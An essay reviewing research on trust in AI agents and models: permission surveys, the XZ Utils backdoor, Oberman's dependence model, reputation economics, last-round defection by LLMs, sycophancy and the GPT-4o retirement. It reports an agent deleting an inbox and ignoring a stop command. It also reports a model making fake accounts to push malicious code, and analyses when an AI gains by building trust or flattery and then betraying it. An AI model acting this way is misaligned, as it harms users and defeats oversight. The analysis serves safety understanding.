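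Surveys of the general public find more caution. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,026 American adults by the fraud prevention company SEON. About 68% used an agent for a personal task at least once a week, but half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details even for a purchase they had requested. In Australia, the research firm Conjointly asked 1,442 adults about ten everyday tasks, and half would not let an agent do any of them without checking first (Laguilles, 2026, *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*). The most widely accepted task was adding items to a shopping list, at 25%.

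People may allow more in practice than they say they would. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a personal agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of these extra ones. When the agent asked to read recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget, 35% let it.

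Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. But they weren't strict when the agent asked, and approved two-thirds of the actions they hadn't requested. Nothing real was at stake, which may have made everyone more relaxed, and Yan assigned some late recruits directly to this group instead of at random. Some people have already given agents access to real money, though. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal agents inside customers' accounts.

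Once an agent has access, telling it to be careful may not be enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instructions didn't prevent this because the agent still had permission to delete messages.

A good reputation helps an agent get access. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation. More said this about an agent working in an isolated environment (82.2%) or one with clearly limited access (81.3%). These figures don't show how much weight people give each factor, but technical limits can help an unknown agent get access. Reputation probably matters most where such limits would make the agent useless, as with a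 personal assistant that needs to read email. However, 58.9% of respondents said they would never let an agent into their email or other personal information.

### From contributor to maintainer

In open-source software, someone with a good reputation can gain access to strangers' computers. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but only its *maintainers* can accept changes and publish new versions. Other software may depend on the project and install those versions automatically. A maintainer of one small component can therefore change what runs on a very large number of machines.

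Most Linux systems include XZ Utils, a set of programs for compressing data. Lasse Collin maintained it unpaid in his spare time. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements, and over the next two years Collin gave this contributor the right to change the code and publish releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor that could have let its creator take control of many servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered it by chance a month later while investigating slow logins on a test machine. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted the new version.

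Jia Tan earned Collin's trust through more than two years of competent work, without needing a following or paying him. Money probably wouldn't have worked, because a stranger offering cash for control of the project would have made Collin suspicious, as Arrow's argument about buying trust would predict. Collin also handed over the rights because he needed help. He was short of time, and other accounts had been complaining about slow updates.

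As far as anyone knows, people were behind the XZ Utils backdoor, but an AI agent could earn maintainers' trust with much less effort. It could send good fixes to hundreds of projects at once, and tired volunteers would have the same reasons to welcome them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, in July 2026 a model the institute was testing made fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. It is much harder to refuse a contributor with two years of good work than a new account, and most such long-term contributors deserve the trust they get.

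### What a new model inherits

Collin gave maintainer rights to an account without knowing who was using it. People who use AI agents are in a similar position whenever the model changes. Claude Code stores a user's permission rules in its settings, so a new model can work under them from its first session. The user may have relaxed those rules based only on hundreds of sessions with older models.

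Usage data suggest that people's trust carries over from one model release to the next. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of Claude Code's longest turns (the top 0.1%) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the only cause. There was also no obvious pause while people tested each new model, though turn length is only a rough measure of how much freedom people give the agent.

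OpenClaw separates the agent from the model more clearly, because users can choose which company's model the agent runs on. Ma and colleagues found that people whose agent kept failing often replaced the model and kept the agent. One user planned to replace Alibaba's Qwen model with Google's Gemma. Users may trust an unfamiliar model less at first, but the permissions they gave the agent stay in place until someone withdraws them.

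A company that makes both the agent and the model gains the most from this arrangement. It can give each new model the access that users granted to earlier ones and change the default for everyone who hasn't chosen a setting, as Anthropic did in August. With OpenClaw, the access stays with the user's installation, and whichever model the user connects can use it. If someone gives the agent a debit card while it is running on Qwen and switches to Gemma the next day, Gemma can spend from the same card.

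## Would an AI gain by building trust now and using it later?

Suppose a bookkeeping agent does careful work for a year, the owner stops checking its payments, and the agent then pays a fake invoice. Whether this plan benefits the agent depends on how much it values later rewards, how likely the owner is to notice, and how long it expects to keep the job. In a recent mathematical model, a patient AI adviser gains by making people dependent on it. Economists have long argued that a good reputation gives its holder a reason to stay honest.

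### When building dependence pays

The model comes from *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, by Adam Oberman of McGill University, and concerns an AI that only gives advice. Oberman writes reliance as ε (epsilon) and lets it change with every round of advice:

**ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))**

Here ε(t) is the share of the person's decisions that follow the AI's advice in round t. A fraction δ (delta) of that reliance fades before the next round. The AI's message can add new reliance with strength η (eta). The message affects only the share of decisions that the person still makes alone, 1 − ε(t), so each message adds less as reliance grows.

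In each round, the AI gives either its best answer, which has an η of zero, or a slightly worse one that builds dependence, for instance through flattery. The worse answer has a positive η but earns c less approval from the user. Approval is the AI's only reward, and it includes a bonus of α (alpha) times ε, because a user who already defers to the AI questions it less and rates the same answer higher. The AI's patience, γ (gamma), is the value it places now on one point of approval in the next round.

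Starting from zero reliance, one flattering message costs c now and raises approval by αη in the next round, then by a little less in each later round as the reliance fades. The discounted sum of those gains exceeds the cost when

**γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ))**

In Oberman's example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and δ is 0, so flattering the user once lowers the AI's payoff by 0.1 in that round and raises it by 0.01 in every later round. The patience threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An AI with a patience of 0.9 always gives its best answer. At 0.95, the later gains are worth 0.19, almost twice the initial loss, so the AI builds dependence.

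A short relationship gives the AI less time to make up for what it loses by flattering the user. For the AI with a patience of 0.95, flattery in the first round of a 15-round session brings in 0.097, slightly less than it loses. In a 16-round session it brings in 0.102, a net gain of only 0.002, which would be very hard to detect in noisy user ratings.

If the relationship has no end, the same AI flatters the user for 64 rounds and stops when ε reaches about 0.47. By then, another flattering message would add only about 0.0053 to each later round, too little to make up for what the AI loses by sending it. The AI gives its best answers from then on, so anyone who started checking them in round 65 would find nothing wrong. A more patient AI, with a patience of 0.99, continues until ε reaches about 0.90.

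These results are sensitive to how quickly reliance fades. If 5% of it faded each round, the threshold would rise to 0.952, and the AI with a patience of 0.95 would never flatter anyone. If 10% faded, the AI would not benefit from flattery, however patient it was.

The model also assumes that good answers build no reliance, but real users surely come to trust an AI partly because it is right. If the best answers built reliance half as fast as flattery did, the extra benefit of flattery would be worth at most 0.095 in this example, less than the AI would lose by flattering. Oberman calls the equation "deliberately a caricature" and leaves out the quality of advice to study the worst case. The model therefore shows that an AI could have a motive to build dependence, but not that the motive is common.

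### Capping reliance or resetting it

One of the two safeguards Oberman considers is a cap on reliance, which keeps ε below a fixed level, such as 0.2, whatever happens in the conversation. In the example, the person would always choose a hard but valuable task if left alone, but the AI's advice favors an easy one. The person loses a share ε of the value in each round, so a cap of 0.2 limits the loss to 20%.

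The AI still has a reason to flatter the user until it reaches the cap. The cap also gives little protection against irreversible steps. If an AI urges someone to sell their house in each of 50 rounds, and there is a 5% chance each time that they follow the advice, the chance that they sell it is 92%. A cap would also make a helpful AI less useful, because it limits good advice as much as bad.

A reset returns reliance to zero after a set number of rounds. In the example, a reset every 15 rounds removes the motive for flattery, because the AI never has time to regain what it gives up by flattering the person. Resets also remove memory and continuity, which users value for good reasons. Neither safeguard reverses decisions the person has already made or restores skills they have lost through disuse.

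Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but the user still remembers earlier sessions. Someone who has stopped checking an assistant's answers probably won't check them in the next session either. Even so, the AI may lose its motive to build trust for later use if nothing after the session counts towards its reward. But if a company judges its AI by how many users come back next month, deleting the AI's notes every evening won't remove that motive.

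### A good name as a bond

In Oberman's model, no one ever catches the AI flattering them and leaves. The risk of losing people this way is central to the economics of reputation. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) ask why a firm would keep its promises if no court could enforce them. In their model, customers can judge a product's quality only after buying it. The firm can cut quality once and keep the savings, but every customer then hears about it and stops buying. The firm keeps its promises only if the future profits it would lose exceed the one-time gain.

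If competition has driven the price down to cost, a firm has no future profits to lose, so it always cheats. Customers who want quality therefore have to pay more than cost, and Klein and Leffler liken the extra to "protection money". Firms compete for this extra income by spending on things that would be worthless without their good name, such as an expensive sign. The name then works like a bond that the firm forfeits if it cheats. If AI agents can build good records so cheaply that customers pay less extra for them, the agents also have less to lose by cheating.

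Suppose an agent's honest work brings in $100 a month for whoever holds its reputation, and the holder values next month's income at 99% of this month's. All the income after this month is worth $9,900 today. A betrayal that ends the business pays only if it brings in over $9,900 on top of that month's usual $100. This threshold is much lower if the betrayal may go unnoticed or the business may end soon anyway.

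| Circumstances | A betrayal pays if it brings in more than |
|---|---|
| No end in sight, certain discovery | $9,900 |
| No end in sight, 10% chance of discovery | $990 |
| 12 more months of service, certain discovery | $1,125 |
| 10% chance of replacement each month, certain discovery | $817 |
| Final month | $0 |

An agent in charge of a $5,000 payment would have reason to be honest only in the first case. The bond is therefore weak for an agent that expects a newer model to replace it within a year.

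The bond can fail even earlier if everyone knows the end date. Klein and Leffler point out that customers who expect cheating in the last period will refuse to pay extra for quality then. The firm therefore has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, so customers stop paying extra in that period too, and so on back to the start. If customers know only that the firm will close someday, the bond can still work.

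Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, proposed a solution in which the name outlives the people who use it. The study notes *Kreps (1990)* (2016) give the argument in numbers. A seller earns 1 by honoring a customer's trust and 2 by abusing it, so a seller who is around for only one period would abuse it. But suppose the seller must buy the firm's name for a price p and can resell it for p unless abuse has made it worthless. Honesty then nets 1 and abuse nets 2 − p, so the seller stays honest if p is above 1. The notes add that this depends on what customers believe. If they expect abuse, they never trust anyone, and the name is worth nothing.

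An AI company is in a similar position to this seller, because a scandal over one model would damage the name it needs for the next. But the model itself is not paid for leaving the brand in good condition when it is retired, so the bond restrains it only if it has some aim that its replacement would also serve.

Mistakes also weaken the bond. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, considers a seller whose good products sometimes fail by chance, so customers can't treat every failure as cheating. Suppose honest effort costs 60% of what customers would pay for a product that works. For the seller to stay honest, its patience must exceed 0.6 if good products never fail, and 0.75 if a fifth of them do. An AI that recommends an overpriced supplier could be corrupt or merely wrong, and its user may be unable to tell which.

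A cheat may also come back under a new name, which Klein and Leffler assume cannot happen. In Cabral's model, the bond then deters cheating only if starting again costs more than cheating saves, and a new AI persona costs almost nothing.

Expert customers can protect other customers. According to *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, a firm may avoid cutting quality because it wants to keep the customers who would notice. Similarly, a developer might make its chatbot answer medical questions carefully because some users are doctors. But this protects other users only if the chatbot can't tell which users are doctors, and it could tell from a saved profile that lists a user's profession.

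### How models behave in the last round

Repeated games can test whether language models change their behavior as the end approaches. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where both players do well by cooperating but each does better by cheating a cooperative partner. The prompt told the models how many rounds there would be. In ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1 and more than 54% of the time through round 9. It never cooperated in round 10, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

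Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started out cooperating close to 100% of the time and fell to 56.9% in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. The approaching end may not explain much of this decline, because Affonso tested the model against fixed strategies, including one that always cheats. The model cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after a partner had cheated.

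Gemini's sudden change is what we would expect if it had cooperated only to protect a reputation that lost its value after round 9. But cheating in the last round is also the textbook solution to this game, so the model may have been repeating something from its training data. Nothing real was at stake, and Affonso ran only one trial of each combination for the most advanced models. The results also vary too much between models to support a general claim about AI. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round, so it built no trust to exploit.

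*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes an agent that also stopped cooperating in the final round. Earlier in the game, the researchers had made its partner cheat in round 6, and the agent retaliated. When the partner made a generous move in round 7 as an apology, the agent cooperated again. If trust is that easy to repair, an agent that betrays its partner loses much less than the whole relationship. Human customers may be less forgiving than this agent.

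### Can a model be patient across conversations?

Affonso's prompts included the full history of each game, so the models did not need a memory of their own. In ordinary use, a model's weights do not change while people talk to it, and each new conversation starts from those same weights. Unless it is given a record of earlier conversations, a model has no information showing that it flattered the same user yesterday.

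A plan could survive from one conversation to the next if it were stored somewhere, such as in a memory feature, an agent's notes to itself or the "spore" files that some of Lopez's chatbot users saved. Operators can usually read such records, so a secret plan stored there could be discovered. Training could also put a long-term aim into the model's weights. Every copy would then start with that aim, and one copy could build trust that another used later, without any message passing between them. The game experiments do not test for this, because nothing in a game affected what happened after it ended.

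Cabral distinguishes two reasons for relying on a seller's record. The seller may have something to lose by cheating, or the record may reveal what kind of seller they are. For a model with fixed weights, the record is more useful as evidence of what the model is like. If it has answered a million tax questions correctly, it will probably answer the next one correctly, whether or not it has anything to lose. That evidence is much weaker in situations the model has not faced before, such as its first chance to move a large sum unsupervised, and it may not apply once the company replaces the weights.

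The company has a clearer reason to be patient. It keeps its subscribers and brand from one model to the next, and it can choose between versions of a model by how many users return. In Oberman's model, γ would then describe the company's patience. The company could end up with an AI that makes users dependent on it, even if each version took into account only the current conversation.

### Flattery without a plan

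*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did, and that sycophantic answers led people to trust the models more. If users also rate such answers highly and developers train on the ratings, each new model could flatter more and gain more trust without any model planning to. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' long-term well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable result of training on approval. It notes that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering.

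Flattery works differently in this account than in Oberman's model, where it loses the AI some approval now and benefits it later. If users like flattery immediately, the initial loss of approval, c, is zero or negative, and the AI needs no patience to build dependence. Resetting the relationship every 15 rounds would then achieve nothing, because the AI would lose nothing by flattering users in the first round.

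Evidence from training data suggests that users prefer agreement, but only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human judgments about which of two or more AI answers was better. In one set, people preferred the more agreeable answer in a pair 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points.

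Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right. When users made mistaken moral claims, people voting on a public website favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while paid annotators from five countries slightly favored the less agreeable one. So whether people reward flattery with approval seems to depend a lot on whom the developer asks and how.

Models may also learn sycophancy before anyone trains them on approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after later training on human preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

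This is good evidence against approval training as the main cause in those models. But the models were small, and their developers used fixed collections of preferences, whereas a company could train on a continuous stream of ratings from its own users. The example answers may also have included text from older chatbots trained on approval, so approval could have had an indirect effect.

A company can make its AI more sycophantic without meaning to. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised models' error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. A company that makes a companion app has good commercial reasons to give it a warm persona, even if the company doesn't want it to agree with users' mistakes.

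Memory can have a similar effect without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Conversation history from a different user also raised it, while long analytical text on other subjects slightly reduced it. Deleting an assistant's memory might therefore reduce flattery by removing the text that prompts it, rather than by making the AI plan less far ahead.

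Flattery risks a company's reputation only if users notice it and object. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed the flattery and stopped chatting with the AI, but kept using it for practical tasks. The company lost some of their trust, but they remained customers. One critic, who warned that such flattery does users no good, suggested that some might accept it "out of loneliness."

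## Do users trust the brand, the weights or the character?

An AI company can benefit from users' trust in one model only if they extend that trust to the next. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. The chatbot kept its name and owner, but thousands of users protested, and some wrote as if a friend had died.

These users could have trusted the ChatGPT brand, the weights of GPT-4o, or the character they talked to, with its humor, warmth and habits of speech. How they reacted when one of these changed would depend on which they trusted.

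| Change | If users trust the brand | If users trust the weights | If users trust the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, same name and manner | Trust stays | Trust falls if they find out | Trust stays |
| Same model and name, new manner | Trust stays | Trust stays | Trust falls |
| Same model and manner, new name | Trust falls | Trust stays if they know it is the same model | Trust stays |
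| New model and manner, same name | Trust stays | Trust falls if they find out | Trust falls |

The August 2025 change belongs in the last row, because GPT-5 had new weights and behaved differently. The protest is evidence that some users trusted something besides the brand, but it doesn't show whether they trusted the weights or the character. To find out, we need cases where only one of them changed. One person can also trust different things for different purposes, such as trusting OpenAI with a credit card number while missing GPT-4o's jokes.

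Users have good reason to care about the weights, because a model's good record may not apply to its replacement. But they can't see the weights. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) covers only the first 48 hours of the protest because OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without publishing the changes, so nobody outside the company could tell which version was answering. People who say they trust GPT-4o can identify it only by the company's label or by how it writes.

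### Six boundaries for an AI's identity

Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Self*, argue that there are many coherent ways to decide what counts as the same AI. They distinguish six, and OpenAI's eventual retirement of GPT-4o affected each one differently.

| Boundary | What counts as the same AI | After GPT-4o left ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One trained model version | No longer available there |
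| Instance | The model running in one conversation | Ended, though the conversation could continue with another model |
| Collective | All the copies running at once | No longer available there |
| Lineage | A series of related models | Continued with newer GPT models |
| Character | A recognizable way of behaving | Survived only if a newer model behaved similarly |
| Scaffolded system | The model with its memory, instructions and tools | Mostly continued, with a different model inside |

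Douglas and colleagues tested whether models could adopt these boundaries as descriptions of themselves, and whether doing so changed their behavior. Their tests don't establish which boundary is correct, and users may use a different one. The boundaries tested don't include the brand, although lineage comes close to it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a user is still talking to the same AI after a company changes the model in the middle of a conversation. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), David Chalmers would say it is the same AI, because the new model takes over the conversation so far. Beckmann and Butlin think it is a new one, because they identify an AI with one model running in one conversation. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, put more weight on memory. They think an AI continues an earlier one if it treats the earlier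 one's experiences and commitments as its own and uses them in its decisions, and that a similar personality is not enough. A company can change the model and keep most of the stored memories, but the new model may use them differently.

None of these theories shows what users care about. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, starts instead from users' ability to recognize a model's style without a theory. In July 2026, a LinkedIn post strung together stock phrases such as "Fair hit" and "One honest caveat", and Loi immediately recognized the style of Anthropic's Claude. A human parodist or another company's model could have written the same text, so recognizing the style did not identify what had produced it. Similarly, an experienced listener can recognize David Gilmour's guitar style in an unfamiliar solo played by someone else.

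Loi concludes that either a character or whatever produces it can continue without the other. A new conversation with Claude inherits nothing from yesterday's, but Claude's character is familiar from the start. A long conversation can also continue on the same model after the character has become unrecognizable.

Loi suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that people may become attached to the character. If so, losing the character could be a real loss to the user even if no continuing AI had ceased to exist, and moving to a new model with the same character might be no loss. People who recognize Claude may only be spotting its catchphrases. Researchers could test this by showing people answers they haven't seen before, with the branding and familiar phrases removed, and asking them to rate how much like Claude the answers sound.

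### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). During the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users organized on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers got it back.

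Users who chose the restored GPT-4o did not always get answers from it. On 2 September, OpenAI announced a system that would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that this could happen in the middle of a conversation on a "sensitive and emotional" topic. Users who valued GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore be switched to another model while seeking that support.

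On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Wu found that users posted more about GPT-4o around the retirement than at any other time between August and March, but this time OpenAI went ahead with it. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, old conversations would continue on newer models. Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in their customized chatbots until 3 April.

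### Why the August protest worked and the February one failed

The February protest was the louder of the two, so the volume of complaints can't explain the different results. OpenAI (2026) says it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to adapt tasks such as creative brainstorming, and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI probably found this easy to agree to, since it had removed the model only days earlier and was offering it only temporarily.

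By January, OpenAI said it had improved the personality of its newer models and given users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Several months after OpenAI restored GPT-4o, only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

That percentage comes from OpenAI, which cited it to justify its decision. Fortune (2026) calculated that it could mean about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The number would be higher if OpenAI was counting weekly users. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because most users could not select it without paying. If one user in twenty had a subscription, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Even subscribers had to select an older model instead of accepting the default.

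The protesters could also put little financial pressure on OpenAI. If all 100,000 of these users had been paying $20 a month and had canceled, OpenAI would have lost $2 million a month, about a tenth of what ChatGPT's mobile apps alone earned in May 2024, according to an estimate Wu cites. Many protesters would probably have kept their subscriptions because they also used ChatGPT for work.

OpenAI may have had another reason that its announcement did not mention. When it launched GPT-5, it described a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an improvement over GPT-4o. The company thus wanted less of the attachment that motivated the protesters. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that they hoped it would die soon. That was one employee's opinion, and we don't know how much such concerns influenced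 the decision.

The protesters may still have gained something. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also gave more notice of some later retirements. GPT-4o's users had about two weeks, while OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

### What the protesters said they had lost

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. About 6% did both. Most posts did neither, partly because Lai included every post with the hashtag under study, however little it said.

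Some of these users seem to have identified their companion with the weights. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote about a character in ChatGPT. But this user may only have doubted that a new model could behave exactly like Rui, and might have accepted one that did. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". This complaint is good evidence against trust in the brand alone, because it suggests that keeping the name and the website did nothing to preserve the friend.

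Other users mainly objected to having no choice. Lai found that 52% of posts that described the change as "forced" or used similar language made an argument about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The first group had only 31 posts, and people who write "forced" are likely to mention rights anyway. Still, someone can object to losing a product they paid for without being attached to its character.

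Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts with enough text to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and Wu assigned up to two reasons to each.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
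| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11.4% |

Wu's category for the most common reason includes emotional support, feelings of safety and grief at losing a relationship, as well as a willingness to rely on GPT-4o's answers. The 30.6% who mentioned the model's style and answers fit Loi's hypothesis more closely, but they too could have been asking for the weights, the character or both.

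Wu used GPT-4o mini, an AI model, to sort the posts. So far, one human coder has checked its work, on 200 posts and only for the classification of reasons. The coder and the model agreed fairly well on the main categories, so the broad ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Selection bias is a bigger problem in all these studies. The accounts in Wu's data represent about 6 in every 100,000 of ChatGPT's estimated daily users, and they posted almost ten times each on average, so a few hundred very active people could greatly affect the percentages. Users who liked GPT-5, or who never noticed the change, had no reason to post under #keep4o. The studies can therefore show why people joined the campaign, but not how common their feelings were among users.

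In Naito's sample of 150 posts, 78% of those in Japanese expressed attachment, compared with 38% of those in English. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others, but the sample can't establish that, since people who post about AI on X may differ between countries in many other ways. Whatever the cause, Lai's English-only figure is a poor guide to how users reacted worldwide.

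### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many protesters said that newer models were colder. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by giving the same scripted messages to GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The 14 scripts covered situations such as grief, panic attacks and a lonely user's growing dependence on the AI. They ran each ten-message script five times on each model, which produced 2,100 answers.

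An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy, o4-mini 8.80 and GPT-5-mini 8.83, differences small enough to be chance. But the score for recognizing a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. Early in a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis score dropped to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

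Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy. They also suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, so it occasionally gave an unusually moving answer that people remembered. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and users did not mount a comparable campaign for it. Keeman and Keeman's explanation is that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini. They may be right, but they did not test whether memorable answers cause attachment.

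The study is only weak evidence that the protesters were wrong. It did not test GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, the models they complained about. The GPT-4o it tested may not have been the version they missed, because OpenAI never released a permanent copy of the later version that ChatGPT used. The AI judge was part of a product made by the first author's company, and nobody had yet checked its scores against human experts' scores. Since all three models scored close to 9, the scale may have been too coarse to detect a difference that users could feel.

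Even if the empathy scores are right, the character could still have changed in other ways that matter to users. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions for *Large Language Lovers*, and some said GPT-4o had suited them because of its humor and spontaneity. An equally empathetic model that was less funny might not suit them as well.

### Companions that change or move

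Companion apps offer better ways to separate trust in the brand from trust in the character. In 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play. The app kept its name and users kept their accounts, but the companions behaved differently. According to a study that Lai summarizes, users felt as if their companion had died. If they had trusted only the brand, the change should have mattered much less. They may simply have missed a feature they had enjoyed, which is harder to rule out.

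The companion app Soulmate shut down. Jaime Banks studied its users in 2024 and found, in Lai's summary, that they described the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death. How they coped depended on whether they thought the companion could exist outside the app. Those who thought it could tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to the app grieved for something they could not get back. People using the same product can therefore disagree about what has to stay the same for a companion to survive.

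Lee and colleagues describe how people move a companion from ChatGPT to another service by copying over its instructions and long records of past conversations. Users may also repeat "anchor words", phrases meant to bring back the familiar personality. At least six of the 13 interviewees had moved a companion, either to a service such as Claude, Grok or Gemini or to a model on their own computer. The move replaces both the brand and the weights, leaving only the memories and as much of the character as the new model can reproduce.

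The results were mixed. One person said her companion on Grok "still says all the same things" but was perhaps "a little less poetic". Another accepted that his companion would be somewhat different on Gemini. Interviewees also found that each service had its own personality. They described Claude as understanding but less spontaneous than GPT-4o, and Grok as having a "frat-boy" manner. A persona written in a few pages of instructions apparently can't override everything the new model learned in training.

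These moves suggest that some people are attached to the character and the history they share with it, since copying the records would have been pointless if the weights had been essential. However, Lee and colleagues interviewed people who had stayed in companion communities, so anyone who failed to rebuild a companion and gave up was less likely to take part. People who had worked hard on the move also had a reason to believe it had succeeded.

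Lai found little discussion of switching to other services, which seems to contradict these interviews. Timing may explain much of the difference. Lai's posts come from nine days in August 2025, when users still hoped to get GPT-4o back, whereas Lee and colleagues collected their data between October and December. People who post under #keep4o are also, by definition, asking to keep the model. Even over Wu's longer period, only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives.

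Some users welcomed a changed character. One person surveyed by Lee and colleagues said that a companion on GPT-5 was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". Most of those interviewed saw updates as something the company did to their companion. Other survey respondents described new safety restrictions as censorship, or said that the companion seemed "lobotomized". These users apparently believed that the real character was still there and that OpenAI was stopping it from speaking, so they could lose trust in OpenAI while staying loyal to a character that it ran.

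Members of companion communities regularly discuss losses of this kind. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) identified six main themes in 1,506 of the most popular posts in a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, and one was coping with model updates and loss. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied 3,930 Reddit posts that an AI classifier had marked as probably written by teenagers, and found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent grief, guilt or a sense of obligation.

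### Hiding the model or changing its label

Protests can't show whether people would notice a new model if nobody told them. Researchers could find out by hiding the model's identity, or by showing people the same answer under different brand names. Two studies have done something similar, but with AI models as the judges.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged their own and one another's writing without labels, with true labels and with false ones. Claude chose its own work 46.7% of the time without labels and 60% with true labels. False labels had the largest effects. For example, Gemini's preference for text labeled as Claude's rose from 11.3% to 51.4%.

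*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found almost no effect of this kind. Eight AI judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions, and they favored answers from their own model even when they could not see which model had written them. Showing the models' names reduced this bias by about 8%. The judges were probably responding mostly to style, formatting or ways of reasoning, which are closer to character than to brand.

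The two studies may have reached different results because they used different tasks and models. Neither is strong evidence about human trust, since an AI judge has no history with a product and no money or friendship at stake. But the studies show that style and brand can influence a judgment separately, so an experiment with people would have to vary both.

Experiments with people provide some indirect evidence. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warning participants about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, so a product's reputation can affect how much people believe it even when the product has not changed. Gallegos and colleagues found no such effect from the labels they tested, but their participants saw only one message and had no familiar character to recognize.

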